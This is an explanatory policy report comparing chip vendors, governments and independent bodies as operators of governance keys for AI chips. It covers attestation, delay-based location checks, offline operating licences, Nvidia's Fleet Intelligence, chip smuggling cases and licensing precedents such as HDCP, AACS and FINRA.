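# Who should operate the governance keys of AI chips: vendors, governments or independent bodies

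## What a chip governance key does and which jobs go with it

AI chips are specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable ones since October 2022, but the rules are hard to enforce once a chip has been sold. Buyers can resell it, and smugglers have moved controlled chips into countries the rules were meant to exclude. Several research groups have therefore proposed building the control into the chip itself, using a governance key. This is a secret signing key, in practice a very long number. A chip would need a signature made with the key to run, or to prove a fact about itself such as its location.

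The governor is whoever operates the key. The governor can let a chip run, stop it by withholding approval, and vouch for it to others, such as an export officer who wants to know whether a chip sent to Malaysia is still there. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars, so their owners have good reason to care who has this power and on what terms.

The published designs mostly leave open who should operate the keys. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a licence that comes "from the manufacturer (or a regulator)". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives the task to a national regulator or a treaty body. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list the issuing of licences among their open questions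 and call it primarily a question of policy. The question is difficult partly because "holding the key" covers several jobs, which need not all go to the same organisation. Distinguishing them takes some knowledge of what happens inside the chip.

### Signatures, device keys and firmware

A digital signature depends on a pair of numbers, a private key and a public key. Only the holder of the private key can sign a message, but anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has changed even one character of the message. The public key doesn't have to be secret, but it must be protected against replacement, because a chip that stores the wrong public key will accept the wrong person's signatures.

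AI chips already check signatures every time they start. The chip vendor, the company that designs and sells the chip (such as Nvidia or AMD), supplies and signs each version of the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The chip loads only firmware with a valid vendor signature, a process called secure boot. A counter that can only go up records the oldest version the chip will accept, so an owner cannot reinstall an earlier release with fewer restrictions.

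Chips also make signatures, using a device key that each one receives during manufacture. This key is a secret unique to the chip, and the chip's owner should not be able to read it. The chip can use it to sign a statement about its identity and the software it is running, which is called attestation. The vendor keeps the matching public keys, so anyone who trusts the vendor's records can tell a genuine chip from an imitation. This is ordinary commercial technology. For example, NVIDIA describes a monitoring product for data centres in which software gathers evidence about each chip and signs it with certificates held on the device.

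Attestation can expose fake hardware that a check of labels and serial numbers might miss. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China when inspectors came. A dummy has no device key, so it could not have answered an attestation request. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation from a powered-on chip as confirmation.

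### Finding out where a chip is

A device key identifies the chip that is responding. The usual proposal for locating the chip is to time its response. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its device key and returns. The server then checks the signature and the elapsed time. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip corresponds to at most about 100 km of fibre between server and chip. If the response takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away by fibre. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area.

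A quick reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one may only reflect congestion or an indirect route. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the timings fail to rule that out. Cheats therefore have more to gain from making replies faster. They could rent private fibre or satellite links that avoid the delays of the public internet, or extract a device key and load it into another chip in an approved place. They could also attack the landmarks.

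The server must set its time limit above the slowest honest reply, so the more honest reply times vary, the more room a cheat has. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to locate chips over the mobile phone network, equates each millisecond of slack with about 100 km of fibre, over which an attacker can relay the challenge to a chip somewhere else. It uses a low-latency 5G service to cut the variation to 2.60 milliseconds, which is enough to reject every attempt at a 300 km relay. So far, this has been shown only in simulation.

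Location checks need not reveal a chip's exact location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that times its own exchanges with a landmark and then signs only the statement that it is in an allowed area. The checks are also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate less than $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) estimates less than $1 million over several years for setup and maintenance. These estimates are hard to reconcile, since both draw on the same 2024 study by Brass and Aarne, but both are small compared with the profits of a major chip vendor. A larger problem is that a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond to a landmark, so the method cannot locate chips between export and installation.

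### A licence from request to expiry

An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip slows down or stops. It takes effect automatically, whereas location verification produces a report that somebody then has to act on. (An export licence, by contrast, is a government's permission for a sale.) The most explicit design is in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), which calls the scheme offline licensing because the chip can check a licence in its own memory without a live connection to the governor.

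1. The owner reads the identity number from each chip and sends the numbers to the governor through a web portal, or even by email. The governor may also ask about the owner, the purpose and the location.
2. If the governor approves, it writes a small file for each chip, which contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic ticks by which a processor works. It signs the file with the governance key.
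3. The vendor's existing servers pass the files on to the owner, which spares the governor from running that part of the system.
4. When the chip starts, and after secure boot, the firmware looks for a licence and tests four things. The identity number must match the chip's own, the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must make sense (a negative one does not), and the signature must match the governor's public key. Without a valid licence the chip returns an error message and does no computation.
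5. With a valid licence, the chip records the licence number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally. The meter counts down with the clock. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's licences run out with use and have no expiry date. His sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days. Thirty days at that speed would take about 3.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. He picks clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they are close to running time, which is easy to write rules about. Other designs meter something closer to the work done. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a budget of arithmetic operations, so that a very large training run would need fresh approval.

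A chip loses whatever remains of its current licence when it loses power. Saving the balance would require memory that the chip can rewrite and the owner cannot, and such memory may be scarce. Recording which licences have been used raises the same problem. Petrie's more secure option is to keep that record in one-way electronic fuses, of which a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, a hundred fuses last for a hundred licences, or a little over eight years at thirty days each, and less if the chip restarts often. This gives the governor a reason to issue long licences. Owners might also stockpile licences in case approvals stop, so Petrie suggests that the governor ask for attestation that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

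A thief who obtained the governance key could produce licences at will. To defend against this, Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or some fraction of an approved group such as two-thirds, to sign each licence. This is related to a threshold signature in cryptography.

The vendor holds another key in the design. The chip reads the governor's public key from its firmware, and the vendor's signature protects that firmware. A vendor could therefore release a new version that names a different governor or skips the licence check. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a hardware successor with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which checks licences for itself. According to Ansari, a block needs about 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of the area of an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The blocks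 hold the governor's public key in read-only memory, which the factory sets permanently. With firmware, the vendor can replace any governor, whether corrupt, careless or honest. Read-only memory prevents such a replacement, so whoever picks the governor has to get it right before the chip leaves the factory.

### Six jobs that need not go together

Even in Petrie's simple scheme, the regulator signs and the vendor delivers. The table divides the work further, into six jobs, and lists bodies that could plausibly do each.

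| Job | What it involves | Bodies that could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Deciding which owners, places and uses qualify | A legislature or export-control agency; a treaty body; the chip vendor, through its sales contracts |
| Installing device keys | Placing a unique secret in each chip during manufacture and keeping the matching public keys | The chip vendor and its factory, perhaps with an outside witness; a separate registrar for the public keys |
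| Signing firmware | Approving the software that enforces everything else | The chip vendor; the vendor and an outside reviewer together, if the chip demands both signatures |
| Measuring location or use | Running landmark servers, collecting attestations, visiting sites | The chip vendor; a regulator; an accredited auditor |
| Issuing operating licences | Judging applications and signing the licences | The chip vendor; a regulator; an independent body; several holders jointly |
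| Hearing appeals | Reviewing refusals and mistaken shutdowns | A court or tribunal; a panel separate from the issuer |

Some of these jobs are easier to reassign than others. Device keys are installed on the production line, and writing firmware takes design knowledge that vendors do not publish, so outsiders can watch or countersign these jobs more easily than they can take them over. Measurement is easier to reassign. In Avellar and Grunewald's plan for delay-based checks, the vendor updates the firmware and runs the landmarks. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, requests a check, and the exporter or end user starts it. They assign most site inspections to either BIS or an accredited auditor, though no accreditation scheme exists yet.

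Issuing licences takes the least engineering and the most judgement of the technical jobs. Petrie argues against giving it to the vendor, because a company may not like the publicity of turning customers down. His paper does not discuss appeals. An owner whose chips stop because of a clerical error would presumably write to the same portal that made the error, and would lose money every day they waited.

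### When the governor is offline

Suppose a governor oversees 100,000 continuously running chips on thirty-day licences, with expiry dates spread evenly across the month. About 3,300 licences come up for renewal each day. A computer can sign that many files in moments, so the main work is deciding whether to renew, and one decision may cover thousands of chips with the same owner.

A cyberattack, a court order or an unpaid bill could take the governor offline. If the outage lasted ten days and chips renewed only at expiry, about 33,000 of them, a third of the total, would have stopped by the end. The disruption could be greater than that, since a large training run uses many chips together and may stall when some of them drop out. If the vendor had switched on licensing for every chip on the same date, they would all expire at about the same time, and the same outage might stop all of the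 chips or none.

Renewing licences early reduces the number of chips that an outage stops. If *N* chips hold licences of *T* days and renew *r* days before expiry, an outage of *D* days stops *N* × (*D* − *r*) / *T* of them, or none if *r* is at least as long as *D*. In the example, renewing five days ahead halves the number of stopped chips to about 17,000, and renewing ten days ahead reduces it to zero. Petrie allows for early renewal by letting a chip store more than one licence. He also describes a fallback for chips without secure memory, which would send the governor a new request every time they start. Early renewal would not protect these chips. If the data centre lost power during the governor's outage, none of them could restart until the outage ended.

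The cushion against outages also slows a deliberate halt, because a chip responds the same way whether its governor has broken down or has chosen to stop signing. If a governor stops signing to halt all 100,000 chips in an emergency, with renewal at expiry only a third have stopped after ten days, and the last one stops on day thirty. With renewal ten days ahead, no chip stops for the first ten days, and the last one runs until day forty. One-day licences would make the halt quick, but a single day's outage would then stop every chip. The choice of licence length therefore depends on how reliable the governor is, and a body that cannot keep a service running around the clock should not issue short licences.

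All of this assumes that chips stop working without a licence. A chip could instead keep running and lose only the governor's endorsement. An outage would then have almost no effect on honest owners, but disconnecting the chip from the network would have almost no effect on a smuggler either, so enforcement would depend on investigators and courts. Location reporting works this way. Avellar and Grunewald say explicitly that their methods detect violations, and that investigation and penalties have to follow. Other designs fall between the two. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, and O'Gara and colleagues mention restricting only one capability, such as memory transfers.

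If the two mechanisms are joined so that a failed location check stops the chip, timing errors can stop honest chips. For example, if an honest chip misses the time limit once in a thousand checks and a server checks it every hour, it will fail about once every six weeks. *5G CATS* also finds that a lock that erases its key after one failure disables honest chips, even with the limit at the 99.9th percentile. It proposes judging a chip on its run of misses over time, which distinguishes a relayed chip from one that misses the limit by chance but makes the response slower.

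### What exists in late 2026

In April 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated the readiness of twenty hardware mechanisms. His "near-term" tier covers mechanisms that need engineering work but no basic research, "requires R&D" covers those that are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" covers those that nobody has a clear route to building. He rated both software-based location checks and attestation that builds on existing commercial security features as near-term. He placed attestation strong enough to resist a hostile state, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced operating licences in the R&D tier. He rated remote disablement as requiring R&D on engineering grounds but speculative on political grounds, because many countries would object to somebody abroad holding the switch. He also rated joint cryptographic control of training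 runs by several parties as speculative.

The location rating is now out of date, at least for one vendor. Nvidia uses its Fleet Intelligence service to verify where chips are, and the service now covers more than 100,000 of them, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location verification on exported AI chips, was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Mandatory operating licences for AI chips remain a proposal.

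The licence check itself is probably not what holds them back. Intel already sells licences that unlock features of a chip, through a product called Intel On Demand. Petrie thought his firmware would be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its chips in 2021, because it doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and deployment, in the best case, twelve. Two years later, Ansari still placed hardware-enforced licensing in the tier without prototypes.

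Physical security is a harder problem. Commercial chip security mostly protects the owner against outsiders, whereas a governance key must be secure against the owner, who has physical access to the chip and as much time as they want. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between eighteen months and four years to harden their chips adequately. The protection may not have to be perfect. Ansari argues that a state laboratory could open and alter individual chips but could not economically do this to thousands of them, and that it may be enough for tampering to leave traces. Traces only help if inspectors check for them, which adds to the measuring job in the table.

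A firmware licence could in principle be added to chips already in use, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* points out that retrofitting depends on first finding the chips, through owners' own reports, intelligence work or whistleblowers. Installing a mechanism at the factory avoids the search, but the paper estimates that new chips would take more than a year to make up most of the world's computing power.

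## The case for the chip vendor

The chip vendor already installs the device keys and signs the firmware, so it could start issuing operating licences without a new institution. The 2024 CNAS proposal lists the manufacturer as a possible issuer. It includes an early version that a vendor could send as a firmware update to chips already due for export, with each operating licence tied to the terms of the export licence.

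Tying the operating licence to the export licence takes much of the discretion away from the vendor. BIS would decide who may have the chips, as it does now, and the vendor would keep signing operating licences as long as the export licence remained valid. That would weaken Petrie's objection about bad publicity, since the vendor could fairly tell a refused customer that the government had made the decision.

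### What the vendor knows

A chip attests to its state by signing measurements of its firmware and settings. To check the attestation, a verifier needs the expected measurements as well as a public key. NVIDIA generates the expected values when it builds each firmware release, and its own online service compares them with what a chip reports and returns a pass or a fail. An outside governor would need the right values for every release before customers installed it, or it would fail chips running legitimate new firmware.

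Even Intel, which designs chips and sells its own attestation service, relies on Nvidia to verify Nvidia's chips. According to Intel's *GPU attestation*, a customer can request a combined check of an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI). Intel verifies the processor's evidence itself and sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. A new regulator would start with much less expertise than Intel has.

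The vendor can also tell a broken chip from a dishonest owner more easily than an outsider could. If a chip misses several location checks, a governor that runs only those checks sees that the chip has stopped responding, which looks suspicious. Nvidia's monitoring service collects memory errors, temperatures and network faults and compares them with the machine's history, so Nvidia might see that the server had been overheating all week. It could then replace the chip and license the replacement. Nvidia says it also draws on its experience running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud.

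Security patching is a similar case. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) lists as an advantage of licensing that owners would have to keep their chips updated, which lets the vendor patch new vulnerabilities. A vendor that issues the licences can refuse, from the day a patch comes out, to renew the licence of any chip without it. If another body issued the licences, the vendor would first have to tell that body about the vulnerability and agree with it on how long owners get to install the patch.

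Another argument for the vendor is that it can rewrite a licence check that runs in firmware. Everyone would therefore still have to trust the vendor if an outside governor were added, and there would be a second organisation that might lose its key or go offline. This argument is good for firmware licences, which could arrive soonest, but weaker for Petrie's later hardware design, in which the vendor can't rewrite the check.

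It is less clear how well the vendor knows its customers. It deals directly with many large buyers, but other chips pass through server makers and resellers. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. The vendor's sales records might have listed only the reseller. Licensing would tell the vendor more, since whoever ended up with the chips would have to apply for licences, but they could still apply through a shell company.

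The vendor could also have a commercial reason to build the mechanism. CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department promise vendors easier access to export markets if they install specified security features. Export restrictions cost vendors so much revenue that easier access could pay for the engineering without public money. BIS took a small step in this direction in October 2023, when it asked for technical proposals to limit the training of dangerous models and said that chips with such features could become exempt from some controls. However, this would reward vendors only for building the mechanism. They would still lose money by using it against a paying customer.

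### Licences that vendors already sell

CNAS notes that some chip firms already offer licences that let them deactivate certain features remotely. Nvidia's virtual GPU software and Intel On Demand are the commercial products most similar to an operating licence, and they work quite differently.

Nvidia's virtual GPU software lets several virtual machines (simulated computers on one physical server) share a GPU. The customer buys licences and loads them onto a licence server, which can run in Nvidia's cloud or on the customer's premises. When a virtual machine starts, its driver borrows a licence for a fixed period and renews it well before it expires, so a short outage has no noticeable effect. If the driver cannot get a licence, the virtual machine runs normally at first, then slows down in stages until some programs no longer work properly. Full performance returns once the driver gets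 a licence.

This is close to the operating licence that governance proposals describe, with expiry, early renewal and a gradual penalty. The option of a local licence server also suggests that a vendor could serve customers who keep their machines off the internet. But the driver enforces the licence, and it is ordinary software on a machine the customer controls. Nvidia can accept that weakness because the worst outcome is unpaid licence fees, but an export control has to hold against people who will spend a great deal of money to get round it.

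Intel On Demand works closer to the hardware. The processor leaves the factory with some features switched off, such as circuits that speed up encryption. When a customer pays for a feature, Intel issues a signed certificate specific to that processor. The customer loads the certificate, and the processor turns the feature on when it restarts. A one-time purchase does not expire, and the processor still works if the customer never buys any features.

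Both products show that a vendor can issue signed permissions and build products that enforce them. A customer without a licence loses speed or an optional feature, but the physical chip keeps working. Neither vendor has had to deal with a licensing mistake that stopped a hospital's or bank's whole data centre.

### Fleet Intelligence: from option to requirement

Location reporting has moved faster than licensing. In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia had built a location-verification feature and had been demonstrating it privately for some months. An Nvidia official said the software would use the security functions of the company's newest chips and estimate a chip's position from communication delays to servers that Nvidia runs. Installing it would be optional. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* said the result would indicate which country a chip is in.

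At the time, Nvidia presented the software mostly as a maintenance tool, an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help data centres save power, spot failing parts and keep their machines running. It said the software could not change how a GPU operates, and that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. These assurances were relevant in Beijing, where the cybersecurity regulator had questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States access to Chinese systems.

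The service, by then called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 and was free to owners and operators of Nvidia's data-centre chips. It remained voluntary until November, when the policy changed, first in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, relaying a Bloomberg report, said that cloud companies there now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, which are in short supply, so Nvidia could withhold something valuable from companies that did not enrol.

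On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still where they should be. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reported that the announcement came in the week when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was due to answer questions in Congress about how the company's advanced chips had reached China.

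Nvidia went from private demonstrations to a compulsory scheme in about a year, through its own commercial terms, while the bill that would make location verification a legal duty had yet to pass. This supports the claim that a vendor can act quickly, although the timing suggests that the requirement was not due to Nvidia's initiative alone.

### What the service measures and who sees it

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads power use, temperature, utilisation, memory and network performance, errors, and the versions of drivers and firmware, and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia. It cannot alter the machine's state. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it collects.

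Nvidia's attestation service also checks enrolled chips daily or on demand, but it covers only the two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia offers monitoring without attestation for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Much of the known smuggling has involved chips that the service does not attest. C4ADS, a non-profit, examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia GPUs moving through Southeast Asian trade routes, according to Tom's Hardware. The models it listed, including the A100 and H100, all predate Blackwell.

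Fleet Intelligence groups machines by "compute zone", which can represent a data centre, a state or a country. In an early version of the service, described in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the customer assigned machines to zones on a web dashboard. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory*, the agent now sends the zone to the service, but the operator still supplies it when enrolling the machine. The command for this, given in NVIDIA's *Usage*, also lets the operator change the zone later or leave it blank.

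A zone label is therefore only the customer's claim about where a server is. An operator could move the server to another country without changing the label. Attestation would not expose the move, because it identifies the chip but not its location. The delay measurements that Nvidia's official described in December 2025 could expose it, but neither the *Inventory* nor the *Usage* instructions describe any such measurement. An auditor would want to know whether the service is reporting a customer's label or a measured location.

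Customers can see their own machines on the dashboard, download an inventory report as a spreadsheet, and set how long the service keeps their data, which is 365 days by default. Nvidia hosts the service and says it collects anonymous information about faults across all the machines. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software, according to Tom's Hardware.

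It is less clear what BIS gets. Nvidia's announcement says the tool enables customers to verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". This sounds like records that a customer produces when asked, and the passage mentions no live feed to the agency. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership* instead describes Nvidia doing the verification during BIS inspections. If customers do it, BIS would want some way to check the evidence that audited companies supply about themselves, whereas verification by Nvidia would leave BIS relying on the seller's word about a buyer.

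TechRadar reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a provider that refuses. *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also given no starting date and no precise method for verifying locations in an audit. When the Southeast Asian rule came in, the company had not said whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status.

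The figure of more than 100,000 enrolled GPUs comes from Nvidia, and other outlets repeat it. It is smaller than the "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs Nvidia says it runs in its own cloud. The figure also does not show what would help most in judging the scheme, which is how many enrolled chips are outside the United States, how many are new enough for attestation, and how many chips that should be enrolled are not.

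### Several vendors, several schemes

Fleet Intelligence covers Nvidia's products. If every vendor governed its own chips, AMD, Intel and each newcomer would need a scheme too. A data centre with two brands of chip might have to apply for licences through two portals, with different licence lengths and appeal processes. BIS would have to compare location reports based on different measurement methods.

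The expense would also fall unevenly, because landmark servers cost little by Nvidia's standards but could strain a start-up with one product. Vendors could share the servers to save money, but they would then need common rules about who runs them and what counts as a failed check, and somebody to settle disputes. That arrangement begins to look like the new institution that vendor control was supposed to avoid.

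CNAS recommends common hardware security standards, which the US standards agency NIST would develop with industry and international standards bodies. Such standards could make the reports comparable, but some vendors might still be stricter than others. Suppose one vendor suspends a licence after three failed location checks and another waits for thirty. Someone who intends to divert chips will buy from the second vendor, and so will some honest customers, because chips that have not been diverted also fail checks occasionally. A regulator could set the number, but it would then have to inspect every vendor for compliance.

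Some vendors are also their own customers. Google designs AI chips and runs them in its own data centres, so under a vendor-run scheme it would issue licences to itself. A small vendor may also go out of business. If its chips needed a new licence every thirty days, they would all slow down or stop within about a month of its closing. To prevent this, another organisation would need a copy of the key and the right to use it, arranged before the first chip was sold.

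### Reporting a location and stopping a chip

Nvidia's record with Fleet Intelligence supports having vendors do the measuring. It gives much weaker support for having them issue operating licences, because the service cannot stop a chip from running. Nvidia also opposes adding that power. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company calling a built-in kill switch "an open invitation for disaster". A vendor that issued licences would have to build the check into its firmware, protect it from tampering by the chip's owner, and defend to customers a feature that Nvidia, the largest vendor, has called dangerous.

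Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the service, then still voluntary, was unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to take part. The November requirement removes that choice for one group of companies. It does not directly affect data centres in China that have bought smuggled chips, and they have no reason to install the agent.

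Enrolment could still help at an earlier stage. Suppose the shell company had been required to enrol the 2,400 chips that passed through Malaysia. The chips would have reported normally during the inspection. Before shipping them, the smuggler could have used the agent's command for leaving the service, which deletes its credentials and ends the reports. Operators also use this command when they retire a machine, so one disappearance would prove little, but 2,400 at once from a new customer would give Nvidia or BIS a good reason to visit.

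The inspectors would have to visit quickly. If they found an empty hall, Nvidia could refuse to sell the shell company anything more and BIS could open an investigation. The company might not care about either, and the chips would keep working in China. If the chips needed operating licences, the governor could also let those licences run out.

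## The case for an independent body

The shell company in Malaysia ordered 2,400 AI chips. An essay in the magazine Asterisk puts the price of an A100 or H100 at between $10,000 and $40,000, so the order would bring its sellers between $24 million and $96 million. A vendor that also acts as governor risks losing orders like this whenever it refuses a licence. An independent body, meaning a governor that neither buys nor sells AI chips and is not a government department, would lose at most a fee.

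Such a body could also hold every vendor to the same rules, which would avoid the problems of separate vendor schemes. Nobody could seek out a vendor with more lenient rules, Google would not issue the licenses for its own chips, and a start-up's customers would not depend on the company's survival.

Foreign buyers may also trust an independent body more than a vendor or a government. O'Gara and colleagues favour government bodies because they want overseers free of commercial influence, but a cloud company in the Gulf may distrust the US government as much as it distrusts Nvidia. The government might stop the company's chips during a trade dispute, and Nvidia, which runs its own cloud, might learn how heavily the company uses them. An independent body could promise to stop chips only on published grounds and to keep usage data from the vendor. Whether buyers believe these promises will depend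 on who controls the body.

### Six tests of independence

Any organisation can call itself independent, so it helps to define the word by features that a sceptical buyer could check.

- Ownership: no vendor, chip buyer or government owns the body or controls its votes.
- Source of funds: no single company provides most of the budget, and the body earns the same whether it approves an application or refuses it.
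- Appointment and dismissal: the heads serve fixed terms, and the companies they govern cannot dismiss them over an unwelcome decision.
- Access to data: the body receives attestations and location measurements directly from the chips, and may use them only for purposes it has published.
- Legal duties: a law or an enforceable contract obliges the body to apply published criteria, give reasons and pay for the damage its mistakes cause.
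- Right of appeal: an owner can take a refusal to somebody outside the body who has the power to reverse it.

An independent body could easily fail the funding test by accident. If it charges for each licence it issues, it loses income whenever it refuses one, and experiments with auditors in other industries suggest that such incentives influence decisions. It could instead charge for each application or collect a levy on every chip a vendor makes.

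### The bodies that license copy protection

Two organisations already issue and revoke secret keys for a whole industry. One is Digital Content Protection, which licenses High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), a system that encrypts video on its way from, for example, a disc player to a television. Intel developed HDCP and wholly owns the licensing body. That body would fail the ownership test, since Intel sells chips that use HDCP.

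A manufacturer joins by signing a standard contract and paying $15,000 a year, and can then order the device keys its products need to work. Under Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024), a million sets of keys cost $15,000, or 1.5 cents per device, and normally arrive within thirty days. Each set has an identifying number. To revoke a television's keys, the licensing body adds their number to a list that film companies send out with their films. A player that finds the number on the list can refuse to send the film to that television.

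The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects films on Blu-ray discs, has broader backing. AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022) lists eight founders: Disney, Warner Bros., IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Panasonic, Sony and Toshiba. Studios presumably want strict protection, while manufacturers want players that are cheap to build and keep working, so each group has some check on the other. The licensing body may raise its fees only as far as its costs rise.

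AACS LA supplies the keys for each player. Every disc carries a block of encrypted data, which the player processes with its keys to get the number that unlocks the film. If somebody extracts a player's keys and publishes them, AACS LA can issue a new block that those keys cannot decrypt. That player then cannot play new discs, but it can still play old ones.

Both contracts allow revocation only on narrow grounds, mainly when someone has copied a key into a second device, a key has leaked, or a government authority has ordered the revocation. Neither body may revoke keys merely because a manufacturer has broken the contract, since that would hurt the people who bought its televisions. The manufacturer pays damages instead, up to $8 million for a serious breach.

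A large studio or manufacturer can ask AACS LA to revoke a key by submitting a sworn statement of the facts. AACS LA must forward the statement to the manufacturer that uses the key unless its members unanimously find the statement inadequate, so a single member can prevent it from being rejected at this stage. If the manufacturer objects, an outside arbitrator decides whether one of the listed grounds for revocation exists, and the party seeking revocation has the burden of proof. A court can review only whether the arbitrator exceeded his or her authority.

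AACS also has something close to an operating licence. Manufacturers may put the same key in many players, but AACS LA retires each shared key about seventeen months after delivering it. The manufacturer has to send its customers a replacement before then, or their players will not play new discs. This shows that a licensing body can routinely expire keys in a mass-market product, though over a much longer period than thirty days.

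These are good precedents for issuing keys but much weaker ones for deciding who should receive them. An arbitrator can settle from documents whether a key has leaked. It is harder to determine whether a new company in Malaysia is a front for a Chinese buyer, and the answer may depend on intelligence that a private body cannot see.

### Competing verifiers

Several accredited firms could do the checking instead of one authority. An accreditor would approve each firm and certify its public key, and BIS or the chip would accept reports signed by any approved firm. If a firm did poor work, the accreditor could withdraw its certificate.

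Pay television similarly assigns testing and registration decisions to different organizations. CI Plus LLP's *CI Plus Device Interim License Agreement* (2025) covers televisions and the plug-in modules that decode paid channels. Each device contains a unique certificate that traces back to CI Plus LLP's root certificate. A separate test partner examines devices and issues the results, while CI Plus LLP keeps the power to void or restore the registration of a whole device type.

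At least one firm is working on independent verification of AI chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project at a government-funded research institute that will add equipment to two servers with eight H100s each. The equipment is meant to verify where the chips are, how their owner uses them and which AI model they have loaded.

The design adds a circuit board that starts before the rest of the server, checks its firmware and signs readings of its power use. Network devices limit and record traffic without keeping its contents. Another machine in the cluster compares these signals with a signed description of the job the operator claims to be running, and issues a receipt. An operator who secretly ran a different job would have to fake several kinds of evidence consistently. The design still relies on Nvidia's hardware to attest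 to which model is loaded.

The institute plans the attacks on this equipment without showing Lucid Computing the plan in advance, and they have agreed to publish the results even if the attacks succeed. The eighteen-month project's goals include detecting any unauthorised move of the chips and estimating computation from power use to within 10%. The company concedes that nobody has worked out how to go from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cannot check undeclared chips.

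Other products focus on what a chip has run. *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk published by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, presents one that uses secure areas of recent chips to record which code ran on which data, where, and on whose behalf. An outside auditor can check this record without receiving the data. Neither product issues operating licences.

Competition would keep prices down and let the accreditor drop one firm without halting the system. But owners would be tempted to hire whichever firm checked them least. If chips accepted a licence from any of five firms, a thief would need only one firm's key and could target the firm with the worst security.

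### Self-regulation under a public supervisor

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit corporation that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. The firms fund FINRA through fees, and most firms that deal with the public have to belong to it. Its board has more members from outside the industry than from inside.

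Membership is FINRA's equivalent of a licence. A new firm submits details of its owners, finances and internal controls, and FINRA normally has 180 days to decide. It can fine, suspend or expel a member after a hearing. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC reviews FINRA's rule changes and can remove its directors for misconduct.

A version for AI chips might require vendors and large data-centre owners to join, with BIS in the SEC's role. It would have clearer legal duties than the copy-protection bodies, which rely on contracts. But chip companies would be members, so it would count as independent only if they could not control its board or its licensing decisions.

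American constitutional law may also limit how quickly such a body could act. In November 2024, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought the firm would probably succeed in arguing that a private body cannot hold that power without government review. A data-centre company whose chips had stopped could make a similar argument.

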